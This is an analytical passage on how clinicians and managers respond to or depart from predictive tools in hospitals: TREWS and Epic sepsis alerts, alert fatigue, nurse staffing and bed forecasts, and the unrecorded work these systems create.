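The developers also have a commercial interest in the results. Katharine Henry, senior author Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to revenue under a license agreement with Bayesian Health. Saria founded the company, and both she and the university hold equity in it.

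### Who answered and who dismissed

The researchers then looked for circumstances associated with a prompt answer or a wrong dismissal. The table below gives their adjusted risk ratios for patients with sepsis. A ratio of 1.22 means the response was 22% more likely in that circumstance, after adjusting for the others.

| Circumstance | Evaluated within three hours | Dismissed, if evaluated |
|---|---|---|
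| Clinician works in the emergency department | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| Clinician evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Many alerts on the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 | 1.01* |
| Evening shift (3pm to 11pm) | 0.98* | 1.20 |
| Night shift (11pm to 7am) | 1.01* | 1.19 |
| Few typical signs of sepsis | 0.99* | 1.28 |
| Patient more acutely ill than most | 0.97* | 1.46 |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |

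*Not statistically significant.

The patient's condition had little effect on whether clinicians responded to an alert, but a considerable effect on whether they dismissed it. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with few typical signs, meaning at most one of high blood lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature. These are also the patients for whom an alert could add most to what a doctor would notice unaided. Clinicians were even more likely to dismiss alerts for very ill patients, perhaps because another illness seemed to explain the measurements.

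These are all associations, and most have several plausible explanations. Emergency clinicians see patients early, before the diagnosis is settled, and US quality rules encourage them to treat sepsis by protocol. They also spend more of their time in the record, where the alert icon appears. The alerts may also be more accurate in the emergency department. When Dutta and colleagues tested a different sepsis model, its score for ranking patients by risk over the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. If TREWS follows the same pattern, emergency clinicians had good reason to dismiss fewer of its alerts.

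The link with recent use is also ambiguous. Using TREWS may teach clinicians to trust it, or clinicians who already like it may use it more. Training would raise the response rate in the first case but might do little in the second.

The evidence linking dismissal to shifts is weaker than it looks. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians with a heavy evening workload may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to confirm it and complete the documentation. Yet dismissals were no more common when many new patients had just arrived on the unit. The adjusted ratio for the day shift was also above 1 (1.12), though not significantly. This puts dismissal above its usual rate on all three shifts, which is hard to explain because together they cover the whole day. The unadjusted ratios, which are easier to interpret, were 0.87 for the day, 1.04 for the evening and 1.15 for the night.

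The study also recorded only what happened inside the tool, so a doctor who saw the icon and started treatment without opening the alert would count as a non-response, as would one who never noticed it. The high response rate limits this problem for TREWS, but the problem would be serious for a system whose users rarely record an answer.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model has far more users than TREWS, but researchers have published much less about how those users respond to its alerts. Most studies of the Epic model test its accuracy, which shows how many useless alerts staff would receive but not what staff do about them.

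Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an independent study published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations. At the threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About seven of every eight flagged hospitalizations did not involve sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. A hospital would therefore have had to evaluate about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could clearly have sped up.

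The model's ranking score at Michigan was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Later tests elsewhere mostly support the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies and found a score of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

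Henry and colleagues contrast TREWS with these results, reporting that clinicians confirmed about one in three evaluated TREWS alerts, whereas the Epic model's precision was 2.4%. The comparison favors TREWS because the first figure relies on clinicians' opinions, while the second counts only alerts that came within 24 hours before sepsis began. The positive predictive value per flagged visit, by each study's own sepsis criteria, was 25% for TREWS and 12% for the Epic model, even though sepsis was less common among the TREWS patients.

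The number of alerts can change quickly, as it did when Covid-19 arrived. According to EHRIntelligence's *EHR Sepsis Alert Volume Raises Clinician Burden Concerns*, Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses reported getting too many. Researchers then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and after their first Covid cases. The share of patients setting off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

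The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but many may have been reasonable, because hospitals had canceled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Even a correct alert, however, is of little use to a nurse who has no time to respond, and the usual next steps were designed for bacterial sepsis and did not necessarily suit Covid.

Few figures exist on how staff respond to Epic's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023. Comparing this with the 89% for TREWS does not show how much clinicians trusted each model. The TREWS figure counts any evaluation during a patient's stay, however late, and the two systems differ in how they present alerts and in the support staff received. The commentary attributes the 13% to alert fatigue and workload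 as much as to the model.

Interviews suggest that clinicians dismiss many of Epic's alerts for reasons other than disagreeing with the prediction. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), clinicians said they dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment. They also dismissed alerts when they were busy with urgent care, when they were not on the team responsible for the patient, or when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, in which case they agreed with the prediction.

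Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which can be retrained on a hospital's own data. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these numbers in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, setting each model to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

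| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would still have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a threshold that works at one hospital could produce far too many or far too few alerts at another.

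Alerts also cluster at the start of a visit. Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version in Boston without retraining it and found that 13.6% of its predictions in the first two hours were high enough for an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards. Much of the burden therefore falls on the staff who receive new patients, when they have the most to do for them.

None of these tests shows whether clinicians respond to the new version more often. The model ran silently in the studies by Tuttle and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, so no clinician could respond. Wong and colleagues studied hospitals with live alerts but reported the model's accuracy, not how staff responded to the alerts.

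### When a nurse sees the alert first

The 89% response rate for TREWS counts answers from physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A bedside nurse can also screen a TREWS alert and pass it on if the patient is newly confused or shows signs of a new or worsening infection. The headline figures do not show how often nurses did this or how much the physicians' answers depended on it.

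In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians carry out the recommended steps of care (process compliance). On this view, a physician's failure to comply may have begun with how a nurse responded, or didn't respond, to the alert.

Suppose nurses receive 100 alerts and pass 60 on to physicians, who start the recommended care for 45 of those patients. The physicians' compliance is 75% if the hospital counts only the alerts passed on to them, but 45% if it counts all 100. Persuading physicians to act on every alert they receive would get the recommended care to at most 15 more patients, because the other 40 alerts never reached them.

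Whether those 40 are a problem depends on the nurses' reasons. If they had checked the patients and found them well, they saved the physicians 40 needless interruptions. If they were too busy to look, some patients with sepsis may have gone without treatment. A hospital would need to respond very differently in each case, but it cannot tell which occurred from a log that records only the physician's answer.

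### Alert fatigue

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite research that identifies workload and repeated exposure as two causes of alert fatigue, the drop in response after many unhelpful alerts. Staff lack time to answer when their workload is high, and after repeated useless alerts they come to expect that the next one will be useless too.

A clinician who has seen 24 false alerts for each true one can reasonably expect little from the next and give it only a brief look. But clinicians who stop looking altogether will miss the true alerts too. A low response rate alone doesn't demonstrate fatigue, since clinicians may never have found the alerts useful.

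The TREWS data contain a small sign of alert fatigue. When a unit had received many alerts in the past 24 hours, clinicians were 6% less likely to evaluate a new one in time, but those who did were no more likely to dismiss it. Some clinicians may have stopped looking at alerts while the rest judged patients as before, or those who didn't evaluate the new alert in time may just have been busy with earlier ones.

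However, the high response rate to TREWS is weak evidence of how clinicians would respond to several alerts every shift. The system flagged about 13 patients per hospital per day across the five hospitals, and 1,965 clinicians shared the evaluations. Each clinician therefore had an average of about 14 flagged patients over the whole study, though some will have seen many more.

The stronger evidence for fatigue comes from staff accounts. Before TREWS, one of the hospitals used an alert based on fixed rules. A physician there told Henry and colleagues that it was "irritating" because it recommended another lactate test whenever anyone opened the patient's chart, even after the physician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The hospital had no usable records of these alerts, so the researchers could not compare the old system with TREWS. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis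 care* (2025), a review of studies of staff opinion, lists frequent false alerts and the resulting fatigue among the reasons some professionals give for distrusting such systems.

Staff complaints about alerts are worth acting on, as Michigan did, but they can't show how many true alerts go unanswered because staff receive too many. To measure that, a hospital would need to follow the same clinicians as the number of alerts they receive rises and falls, and know which of their patients were really ill.

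### Why override rates for drug warnings do not carry over

An often-quoted finding on alert fatigue is that clinicians override 46% to 96% of medication alerts. Singh and colleagues trace this range to a systematic review, and cite an earlier range of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts in electronic prescribing. These alerts appear when a doctor orders a drug that might, for example, interact badly with another the patient takes. The doctor overrides the alert by going ahead with the order.

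A doctor can be right to override a correct drug warning. For example, a patient may have taken two interacting drugs for years and have regular blood tests to check for harm. The warning is accurate but does not change the best treatment. A sepsis alert is a claim about something uncertain, and the patient's later course gives at least a rough idea of whether it was right. Override rates for the two kinds of alert therefore measure different things, whether or not the overrides were justified.

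Drug warnings and sepsis alerts also appear at different moments. A drug warning concerns an order that the doctor is placing, and the doctor usually has to deal with it to finish the order, so the software can record the outcome automatically. A sepsis alert may appear while the clinician is with someone else. The right response may be to examine the patient, wait for a test or do nothing new because treatment has begun, and the clinician can do any of these without touching the alert.

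Forecasts are also repeated, so a patient whose risk stays high can trigger repeated alerts unless the hospital mutes them. If a clinician properly assesses the patient after the first of four alerts and ignores the other three, the recorded non-response rate is 75%, even though the patient received the attention the model was meant to prompt.

Hospitals can also change a forecast's override rate by moving the alert threshold. A lower threshold produces more false alerts and so more dismissals, even if clinicians judge patients as they did before. An override rate for a sepsis model means little unless it is reported with the threshold and the positive predictive value.

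Singh and colleagues, who work on AI for long-term conditions, instead group sepsis scores with drug warnings as one-off decisions that reveal little about the clinician's reasons. They contrast both with recommendations for chronic illness, which recur over months while the software tracks the results. They are right that a single click on either kind of alert reveals very little, but it does not follow that the rates for the two kinds are interchangeable.

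Comparing TREWS alerts with drug warnings can be misleading. Clinicians dismissed or never answered 20,947 of the 31,591 TREWS alerts. If these count as overrides, as drug warnings do when they fail to change an order, the override rate is 66%, well within the range people cite as proof that clinicians ignore alerts. But clinicians had evaluated 89% of the alerts, and most of the patients whose alerts they dismissed did not meet the criteria for sepsis.

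## Why managers depart from staffing and bed forecasts

Staff are especially likely to be forced to depart from operational forecasts, even ones they agree with, because acting on these forecasts often depends on other people. A manager who agrees with a staffing forecast still has to find nurses who are free the next day and willing to come in, and a doctor who agrees with a discharge forecast may need a nursing home to accept the patient. A clinician who agrees with a sepsis alert, by contrast, can usually order the antibiotics without anyone else's help.

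### From a forecast to a roster

Emergency departments typically staff in two stages. Managers fill the base shifts weeks ahead, using average patient numbers and a set ratio of patients to nurses. Shortly before the shift, they call in "surge" nurses if they expect more patients than they planned for, and usually pay them extra. A forecast can inform either decision. If a department expects 80 patients at once and allows four patients per nurse, it needs 20 nurses, so a manager with 18 on the base roster has to call in two surge nurses.

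How many nurses to book early depends partly on price. Suppose a base nurse costs $60 an hour and a surge nurse $90 (all the numbers in this example are invented). Booking a base nurse costs $60 whether or not the department turns out to need one. Leaving the place open costs $90 multiplied by p, the chance that the department will need the nurse. Booking early is cheaper when

p × 90 > 60

or when p is above 67%. This assumes that the manager can always find a surge nurse. If the manager succeeds only half the time, and an hour without a needed nurse does harm that the hospital values at $180, leaving the place open costs p × (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 180), or p × 135. The threshold falls to 44%. A hospital that struggles to find surge nurses should therefore put more people on the base roster, however good its forecasts are.

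Deciding later allows a more accurate forecast, but the gain is sometimes small. In *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025) built one model for each of two stages, base and surge. The base model used coarse information such as the day of the week and time of day. The surge model ran the day before the shift and added current information, such as the number of patients in the department and the weather forecast. The average error was 13.4% for the base model and 12.1% for the surge model. Both models were simple linear regressions, and the two more complex machine learning methods the researchers tried for the surge stage were no more accurate.

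Waiting improves accuracy more within the day, but leaves little time to act on the forecast. In *Early Warning Software for Emergency Department Crowding*, Tuominen, Koivistoinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether hourly forecasts at Tampere University Hospital in Finland could predict severe crowding at some point in the next 24 hours. From January to May 2022, the midnight forecasts were no better than chance, while the ranking score of the 1pm forecasts was about 0.84. Crowding was most common at 6pm, so a manager who waited for the 1pm forecast would have had about five hours to find staff.

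Under the hospital's existing crowding rule, once the department passed a set occupancy, the physician in charge had to call in more staff, and other facilities had to accept its patients even if they were full. Tuominen and colleagues hoped to trigger these steps earlier, but they left a pilot with staff to future work. A login problem stopped the software for 12% of the hours in the study, which would have given a manager good reason to keep a plan that did not depend on it.

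### A pilot of staffing advice in an emergency department

Hu and colleagues gave managers forecasts in a 2022 pilot at a large academic medical center, in an adult emergency department with about 90,000 visits a year. After a three-week practice run, managers staffed the department as usual, without forecasts, for 57 control days, from May 2 to June 27. They then received daily advice for 69 days, until September 4.

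Each morning between 7 and 10, the hospital's informatics team entered recent arrival counts into the software, which forecast the next day's arrivals and recommended how many nurses each shift should have. Nursing leaders received both by email before noon. If the recommendation was higher than the planned staffing, they tried to recruit more nurses at incentive pay. Every day, they used links in the email to report whether they had followed the recommendation and, if not, why. The pilot therefore has a complete record of their reasons, which most alert logs lack.

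The software never recommended fewer nurses than planned, so a manager could not use its advice to justify sending anyone home.

For day shifts, managers reported following the recommendation on 12 of the 69 days (17.4%) and being unable to find enough nurses on 28 (40.6%). Across all shifts, the third most common answer was that they had called in more nurses because they expected a busier department. This is an ordinary override, because the manager disagreed with the forecast and acted on their own judgement. On average, the department had 3.5 fewer nurses on duty than the software recommended.

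Managers' stated reasons suggest that a shortage of nurses was a bigger obstacle than distrust of the software, though the adherence rate of 17.4% alone would suggest distrust. However, these are managers' own accounts, and "could not find enough nurses" could describe a manager who called everyone on the list or one who gave up after a few calls.

The table compares the two periods. The first three staffing rows are averages at any given hour.

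| | Control (57 days) | With advice (69 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 244.8 | 249.0 |
| Base nurses on duty | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Surge nurses on duty | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| All nurses on duty | 21.1 | 18.6 |
| Hours from arrival to first evaluation | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Hours of treatment | 4.75 | 4.93 |
| Hours waiting for a ward bed, if admitted | 4.70 | 4.25 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 0.10% | 0.11% |
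| Nurses in the department at the start | 60 | 53 |
| Of these, with over five years' experience | 18 | 13 |
| Share of nursing hours worked by travel nurses | 27% | 19% |

The fall in surge staffing and the longer wait to be seen were statistically significant. The differences in patient numbers, base staffing, treatment time, the wait for a ward bed and patients leaving before being seen were not. The figures for experience and travel nurses (temporary staff on short contracts) come from the paper's table because its text gives different numbers in places.

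The last three rows help explain why managers could not find people. The department started the second period with seven fewer nurses than the first, and it relied less on travel nurses. The second period also covered July and August, when more staff may have been on vacation. Incentive pay did not rise when nurses got less notice, and Hu and colleagues suggest that higher pay for short notice might have attracted more nurses.

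### Where the saving came from

Hu and colleagues report that nurse staffing cost $162 an hour less with the advice than in the control period, or $1.4 million over a year. They attribute the saving to a better match between nurses and patients. But their published averages suggest that much of it came from the shortage of nurses, an inference the paper does not draw.

The department had 18.6 nurses on duty in the second period, 2.5 fewer than the 21.1 in the control period. The $162 saving works out to about $65 for each hour of nursing that the hospital no longer paid for, so having fewer nurses could account for the whole saving without any improvement in forecasting. The second period's staffing was also 3.5 nurses short of the software's recommendation, which was therefore about 22.1. If managers had followed that recommendation in full, the department would have had one more nurse on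 duty than in the control period and would probably have spent more.

The base roster supports the same conclusion. The paper lists the number of nurses planned for each shift of the week, an average of 21.6 at any hour. If the roster and the payroll count the same nurses, the day-ahead forecast added only about half a nurse to the roster on average. Most of the shortfall would then be places that managers had known about for six weeks and still could not fill.

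Two arguments support the reported saving. First, the researchers adjusted for waiting times, so their $162 estimates the saving for the same wait. Second, the longer wait was worth little in staffing costs. In their regression, shortening the average wait by a minute went with $3.44 an hour in extra staffing cost, so the rise of about 3.6 minutes would be worth only about $12 an hour. But the $3.44 figure is a correlation in one department's data, and it does not include the strain on the nurses who were there.

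The other argument is that the gap between staffing and workload narrowed. Hu and colleagues compared the number of patients the nurses could care for, at four each, with the number who needed care, and the average squared gap fell by 34%. But having fewer nurses could have caused this by itself. In the control period, 21.1 nurses had capacity for 84 patients, while the paper's arrival rates and treatment times imply an average workload of about 54 to 69, so cutting staff by any method would have narrowed the gap. If the department had that much slack, it could have saved money without a forecast, and a recommendation of 22 nurses was too high. But these averages don't show the busiest hours, when the extra nurses may have been essential.

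The forecast may still have helped. The new base roster put 20 nurses on Monday's early day shift and 16 on Wednesday's, and moving nurses to busier days can improve care at no extra cost. The pilot cannot isolate this effect because it compared one department before and after the change, without a control hospital, while the workforce was shrinking.

How much departing from the advice lengthens waits is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues estimate that each nurse below the recommended number added two minutes to a patient's wait, and that staffing more than 20% below it added a further 2.3 minutes. But their regression also includes the actual numbers of base and surge nurses, so the two-minute figure is a comparison between shifts with the same staff and different recommendations. Removing one surge nurse changes two terms in the regression, for a net increase of about 0.85 minutes (2.02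 minus 1.17). On these two estimates, losing 2.5 nurses would add between two and five minutes. The observed rise of 3.6 minutes is within that range, which is consistent with the shortage having lengthened waits.

The cost measure covered nurses' pay but not the work that the system created for the informatics team, who entered data daily, and for managers, who spent time recruiting and filling in reports. Recruiting probably took longest on the days when it failed. The researchers also warn that frequent short-notice calls to work could cause stress and seem unfair if the same nurses always get them, but they did not measure either effect.

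### Forecasts of discharges and intensive care beds

Bed forecasts also depend on other people. Na and colleagues built models that estimate how likely each patient at seven Connecticut hospitals is to be discharged. During their pilot, when the model predicted that a patient would soon go home but the patient wasn't ready, the doctor noted what was delaying the discharge. The developers used these comments to add missing information to the models.

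The software could not detect some barriers to discharge. Nurses and case managers often recorded these in free-text notes, for example when a patient was waiting for a care facility's approval or the team was discussing palliative care. The software also took its data at midnight and delivered predictions at about 8am, so the predictions did not reflect overnight events that doctors might know about. A doctor who kept a patient in hospital for such a reason was acting on information missing from the forecast.

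Staff can also change the forecast instead of overriding it. The first version of the green alert, which marks likely discharges, was right 70% of the time at the main hospital and caught 60% of patients who left within 48 hours. After three months, the medical team asked for more discharge candidates and accepted more errors. With a lower threshold, the alert caught 75% of discharges and was right 62% of the time.

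More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers were using the tool by April 2023. Na and colleagues estimate that it shortened the average stay by 0.67 days, from a comparison of 15 hospital units that had fully adopted it with 12 that had not. The calculation is worth following:

| Average stay in days, January 15 to April 15 | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that adopted the tool | 4.76 | 4.98 | +0.22 |
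| Units that had not | 4.96 | 5.85 | +0.89 |

Stays lengthened slightly in the adopting units over the two years, but by 0.67 days less than in the other units. This difference is a real benefit only if stays in the adopting units would otherwise have lengthened as much as in the others. The hospitals gave the tool first to units with doctors who championed it, and those doctors may have been working to shorten stays in other ways. The analysis also compares whole units, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from staff acting on particular forecasts.

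The doctors' own forecasts were less accurate than the model's. Each day, the ward team entered an expected discharge date, and for discharges within 48 hours these dates had a ranking score of 0.52 to 0.69, depending on the hospital, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for the model. Doctors still caught more of the actual discharges than the green alert did at most of the hospitals, but they also made more false predictions. When both the doctor and the alert predicted a discharge, they were right 67% to 72% of the time, compared with 41% to 60% for the doctor alone. A planner who needs more certainty about a free bed could therefore count only the patients for whom both predict a discharge.

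Expected discharge dates may score poorly because doctors enter a date to complete the form and then don't update it, not necessarily because they judge badly. *Development of a machine learning model* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in how staff at a large London hospital trust book intensive care beds for planned surgery. In a three-week test in 2024, 81 of 710 patients went to intensive care after their operation. Staff had requested a bed in the electronic record for only 71.6% of those 81, and 34% of the patients with a request never went.

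The researchers' model estimated each patient's chance of needing intensive care and added these up to forecast the number of beds needed. On the day before surgery, it was more accurate than the booking system at two of the trust's three sites and less accurate at the third. A manager at the third site would have been right to trust the bookings over the model, which is one reason to compare a forecast with each hospital's existing method before pressing staff to follow it.

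The test also showed how late paperwork can weaken a forecast. A version of the model that used staff's assessments from before surgery did better on past records, where those forms were 85% to 95% complete. In live use they were only 45% to 55% complete, and the simpler version did better. Hunter and colleagues ran the model silently, with only the research team seeing its predictions, so the results don't show whether managers would have followed it.

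### The NHS forecast of emergency demand

The NHS tool that forecasts emergency demand has been in use much longer than the pilot by Hu and colleagues, but far less is known about what users do with its forecasts. NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) dates the tool's development to April 2021, with Faculty AI as a partner until 2023. The tool now forecasts all attendances as well as admissions.

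The published claims are mostly about accuracy and availability. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* reports that staff in nine pilot trusts helped develop the tool, and that it predicted admissions about twice as accurately as a baseline model. It also quotes an enthusiastic manager at one hospital. In December 2025, the UK government reported positive early feedback and said managers were making better decisions about staffing and capacity, but gave no figures for waits, costs or changed rosters.

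Later data have not filled this gap. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) lists results for five products on the platform that hosts the forecasting tool, but not for the tool itself. One of the five, OPTICA, tracks patients who are ready to leave hospital but does not forecast demand. After hospitals adopted it, delayed days fell by about 14% among patients who had stayed more than a week. NHS England warns that such before-and-after figures cannot establish cause and effect.

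An independent evaluation of the platform may eventually provide better evidence. Imperial College London's *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), a draft plan, starts with OPTICA and a product for managing operating theaters, and three more products are under discussion. The evaluators plan to compare trends before and after each hospital adopted a product, test whether heavier use is associated with larger effects, and ask staff about unintended results such as extra workload.

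Measuring use will be harder for the demand forecast than for many other products. Since December 2024, users have been able to download the figures as a spreadsheet, and in July 2025 NHS England set out plans to feed them into another product that regional planners use. Counting how often people open the tool could therefore miss managers who rely on the forecast elsewhere, and may include people who open it every morning but never change a shift because of it.

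In *Emergency Department Optimization and Load Prediction in Hospitals*, Padthe, Kumar and colleagues (2021) describe a dashboard that their company, KenSci, piloted for six months in a suburban American emergency department. It forecast the number of patients two, four and eight hours ahead. At the end of every shift, the charge nurse (the nurse running the department) recorded on a form whether they had used the dashboard and whether it had led them to call in staff or send anyone home. The form was a simple way to connect forecasts with decisions, but the paper reports only the accuracy of the forecasts, not the results from the forms.

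### Simulations in which every nurse turns up

Because evidence from live use is scarce, researchers often test staffing forecasts in a computer model of a hospital. This lets them compare policies under identical conditions, but they usually assume that the hospital can carry out every recommendation.

In *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*, Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026) simulated a year in a large American emergency department. When the waiting room became too full, the simulated hospital opened ten hallway beds, brought in five temporary nurses and stopped accepting transfers from other hospitals. These measures took three hours to start. Triggering them from a forecast six hours ahead, rather than after crowding appeared, reduced the time the department spent above its crowding threshold. Although all five nurses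 came every time, waits and total time in the department did not improve significantly.

*From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (Yang, Feelders and Siebes, 2026) similarly assumes that every nurse an intensive care unit requests arrives two hours later and works for eight hours. Its method adds up patients' predicted risks to estimate how many nurses a 30-patient unit will need. Compared with a policy that only reacted to demand, this method cut the staffing cost from 33.9 to 23.4 units, with a slightly larger shortage of nurses (16.6 against 14.4). Managers in the live pilot had most of a day to find nurses and still often failed, so assuming that every request is filled in two hours looks optimistic.

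A simple formula shows what difference this makes. If R is the recommended number of nurses, B the number already on the roster and A the number of extra nurses who are able and willing to come, then

nurses on duty = the smaller of R and B + A

provided that the manager tries to follow the recommendation. Suppose the roster has 18 nurses and only two more can come. A forecast that recommends 22 nurses produces 20, and so does a better forecast that recommends 24. Accuracy makes a difference only if one of the forecasts recommends fewer than 20. The simulations in effect set A high enough never to matter. On days when it does matter, a hospital would gain more from a larger pool of nurses, or from booking earlier, than from a more accurate model.

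Researchers could make their simulations more realistic by drawing A from a hospital's record of how many nurses it asked to come in and how many did. Few hospitals are likely to keep such a record in usable form, since payroll data don't include calls to nurses who declined.

### What experiments with retail managers can add

Retailers have also had to decide how much freedom to give managers who work with forecasting and pricing software, and they have reasons to keep people involved. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe what happened when algorithms set prices without supervision. One textbook reached a price of $23 million, and thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A manager would have stopped these errors, much as most of the intensive care physicians in the simulated ward rejected extreme doses.

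Subtler overrides are harder to judge because a manager may know something that the software does not, or may only think so. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) used an experiment at a car-parts retailer to measure how giving merchants the power to override a data-driven tool affected profit. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando, a large European online retailer where algorithms price most products, to measure how managers' interventions affected the company's commercial results.

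Hospitals could adopt this approach more safely than any particular result. On randomly chosen days, a nursing manager would follow the recommendation as far as the supply of nurses allowed. On other days, the manager would see the recommendation but could depart from it. Comparing waits, costs and staff strain on the two sets of days would show whether the manager's judgement improved on the forecast. A before-and-after study cannot show this, because other conditions change along with the software. Managers would still need to be able to add nurses whenever they thought patients were at risk, which would make the comparison less clear.

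Results from shops would transfer poorly to hospitals for two reasons. First, a retail manager who overrides a price can put the new price into effect, so the override normally reflects a choice. In the emergency department pilot, managers could not find enough nurses on 28 of 69 day shifts, and an analyst who counted those shifts as overrides would blame managers' judgement for a shortage. Second, profit is a single figure that a company can calculate soon after a sale, while a nursing manager has to weigh waits against cost, the risk to patients and the exhaustion of colleagues who have already worked extra shifts.

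The reason for allowing discretion probably does transfer. A recommendation of 20 nurses does not account for experience, and more than half of the nurses in the pilot department had less than a year of it. A manager who knows that tomorrow's shift consists mainly of beginners may be right to ask for 21. To learn whether such decisions help, a hospital would need to record both how many nurses the manager wanted and how many were available, because when nobody else can come in, the roster is the same whether the manager's judgement was good or bad.

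## The manual work that models create and records miss

In Hu and colleagues' staffing pilot, staff had to enter patient counts, telephone nurses and file reports, and the reported saving left out that time. Bedside models create similar unrecorded work, which is staff time and effort that a system needs or causes but that does not appear in any log, budget or evaluation. A hospital that overlooks this work will overestimate what a model saves and may also cut the staff who make the model useful.

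| Work | Who usually does it | Trace it leaves | Why it escapes the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding the model: entering and correcting data | Bedside nurses | The data and the time of entry | It looks like ordinary record-keeping |
| Watching scores on a dashboard | Rapid response or charge nurses | A login, perhaps page views | Most of the time nothing happens, so there is no event to count |
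| Checking an alert at the chart or bedside | Nurses and doctors | Chart views in the audit log, often nothing from the bedside | The log does not link the check to the alert |
| Passing the message on | Nurses, then doctors | A phone log at most | Few people write down failed calls or conversations |
| Documenting a reply | Whoever receives the alert | A click or a short note | Each reply takes little time, and the log keeps only the answer |
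| Acting on the alert | Doctors order, nurses carry out | Orders and treatments | The hospital attributes the work to the patient's illness |
| Explaining an override | Mostly doctors | A menu choice or comment | Managers treat it as data about compliance |
| Maintaining the system | Analysts, trainers, clinical advisers | Project accounts, meeting calendars | The accounts may leave out trainees and clinicians who help |

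### Feeding the model

Registered nurses are at the bedside more often than any other hospital professionals (Rossetti, 2026), so they supply much of a model's data. They would take and record most vital signs even without a model. A model adds work when it requires information that staff did not previously record.

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of one such item at the Mayo Clinic. Nurses on four units rated how worried they were about each patient on a five-point scale, at the start of every shift and whenever their worry changed. The ratings covered 31,159 patient-shifts, during which 169 patients had one of the events the study tracked, or about one event per 184 patient-shifts. If a rating takes 15 seconds (an invented figure), the nurses spent about 130 hours in total. But each nurse would have spent only a minute or two per shift,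 which hardly anyone would report as a burden.

Staff may leave this work undone when they are busy. In Hunter and colleagues' London test, only about half of the pre-surgery forms were complete in live use, and the model that relied on them did worse. Reinmund and colleagues cite a study of care workers who had to collect and enter large amounts of data for a machine learning tool, and report that this kind of work reduces use of a tool and encourages workarounds.

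Nurses also connect systems that do not exchange data properly. Piras and Zanutto (2016), in *Tinkering Around Healthcare Infrastructures*, studied a hospital information system over many years and concluded that it was effective largely because of nurses' "junction work", which kept data flowing between electronic systems. A forecasting model that draws on several databases needs the same links, although the system they studied was not a forecasting model.

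### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, the model estimates how likely each patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier alerts at Duke had fatigued staff without improving outcomes. The team therefore assigned the new alerts to rapid response nurses, who normally help with deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital.

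The nurse watches a tablet that shows each emergency patient as a colored card. Black means the patient already meets the sepsis criteria, and red means high risk. For every black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and calls the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse tracks the recommended tests and treatments until staff complete them and writes a standard note in the health record.

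About 14 patients a day met the criteria and another seven were at high risk, so the nurse had to read the charts of about 21 patients and discuss each one. Nurses did this alongside their other duties and handed over the tablet at the end of each 12-hour shift.

Weekly reports showed how many patients appeared in the software, how long they stayed on the first list, and whether they received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. But the measures that Sendak and colleagues list do not include the number of calls, their length or how often nobody answered.

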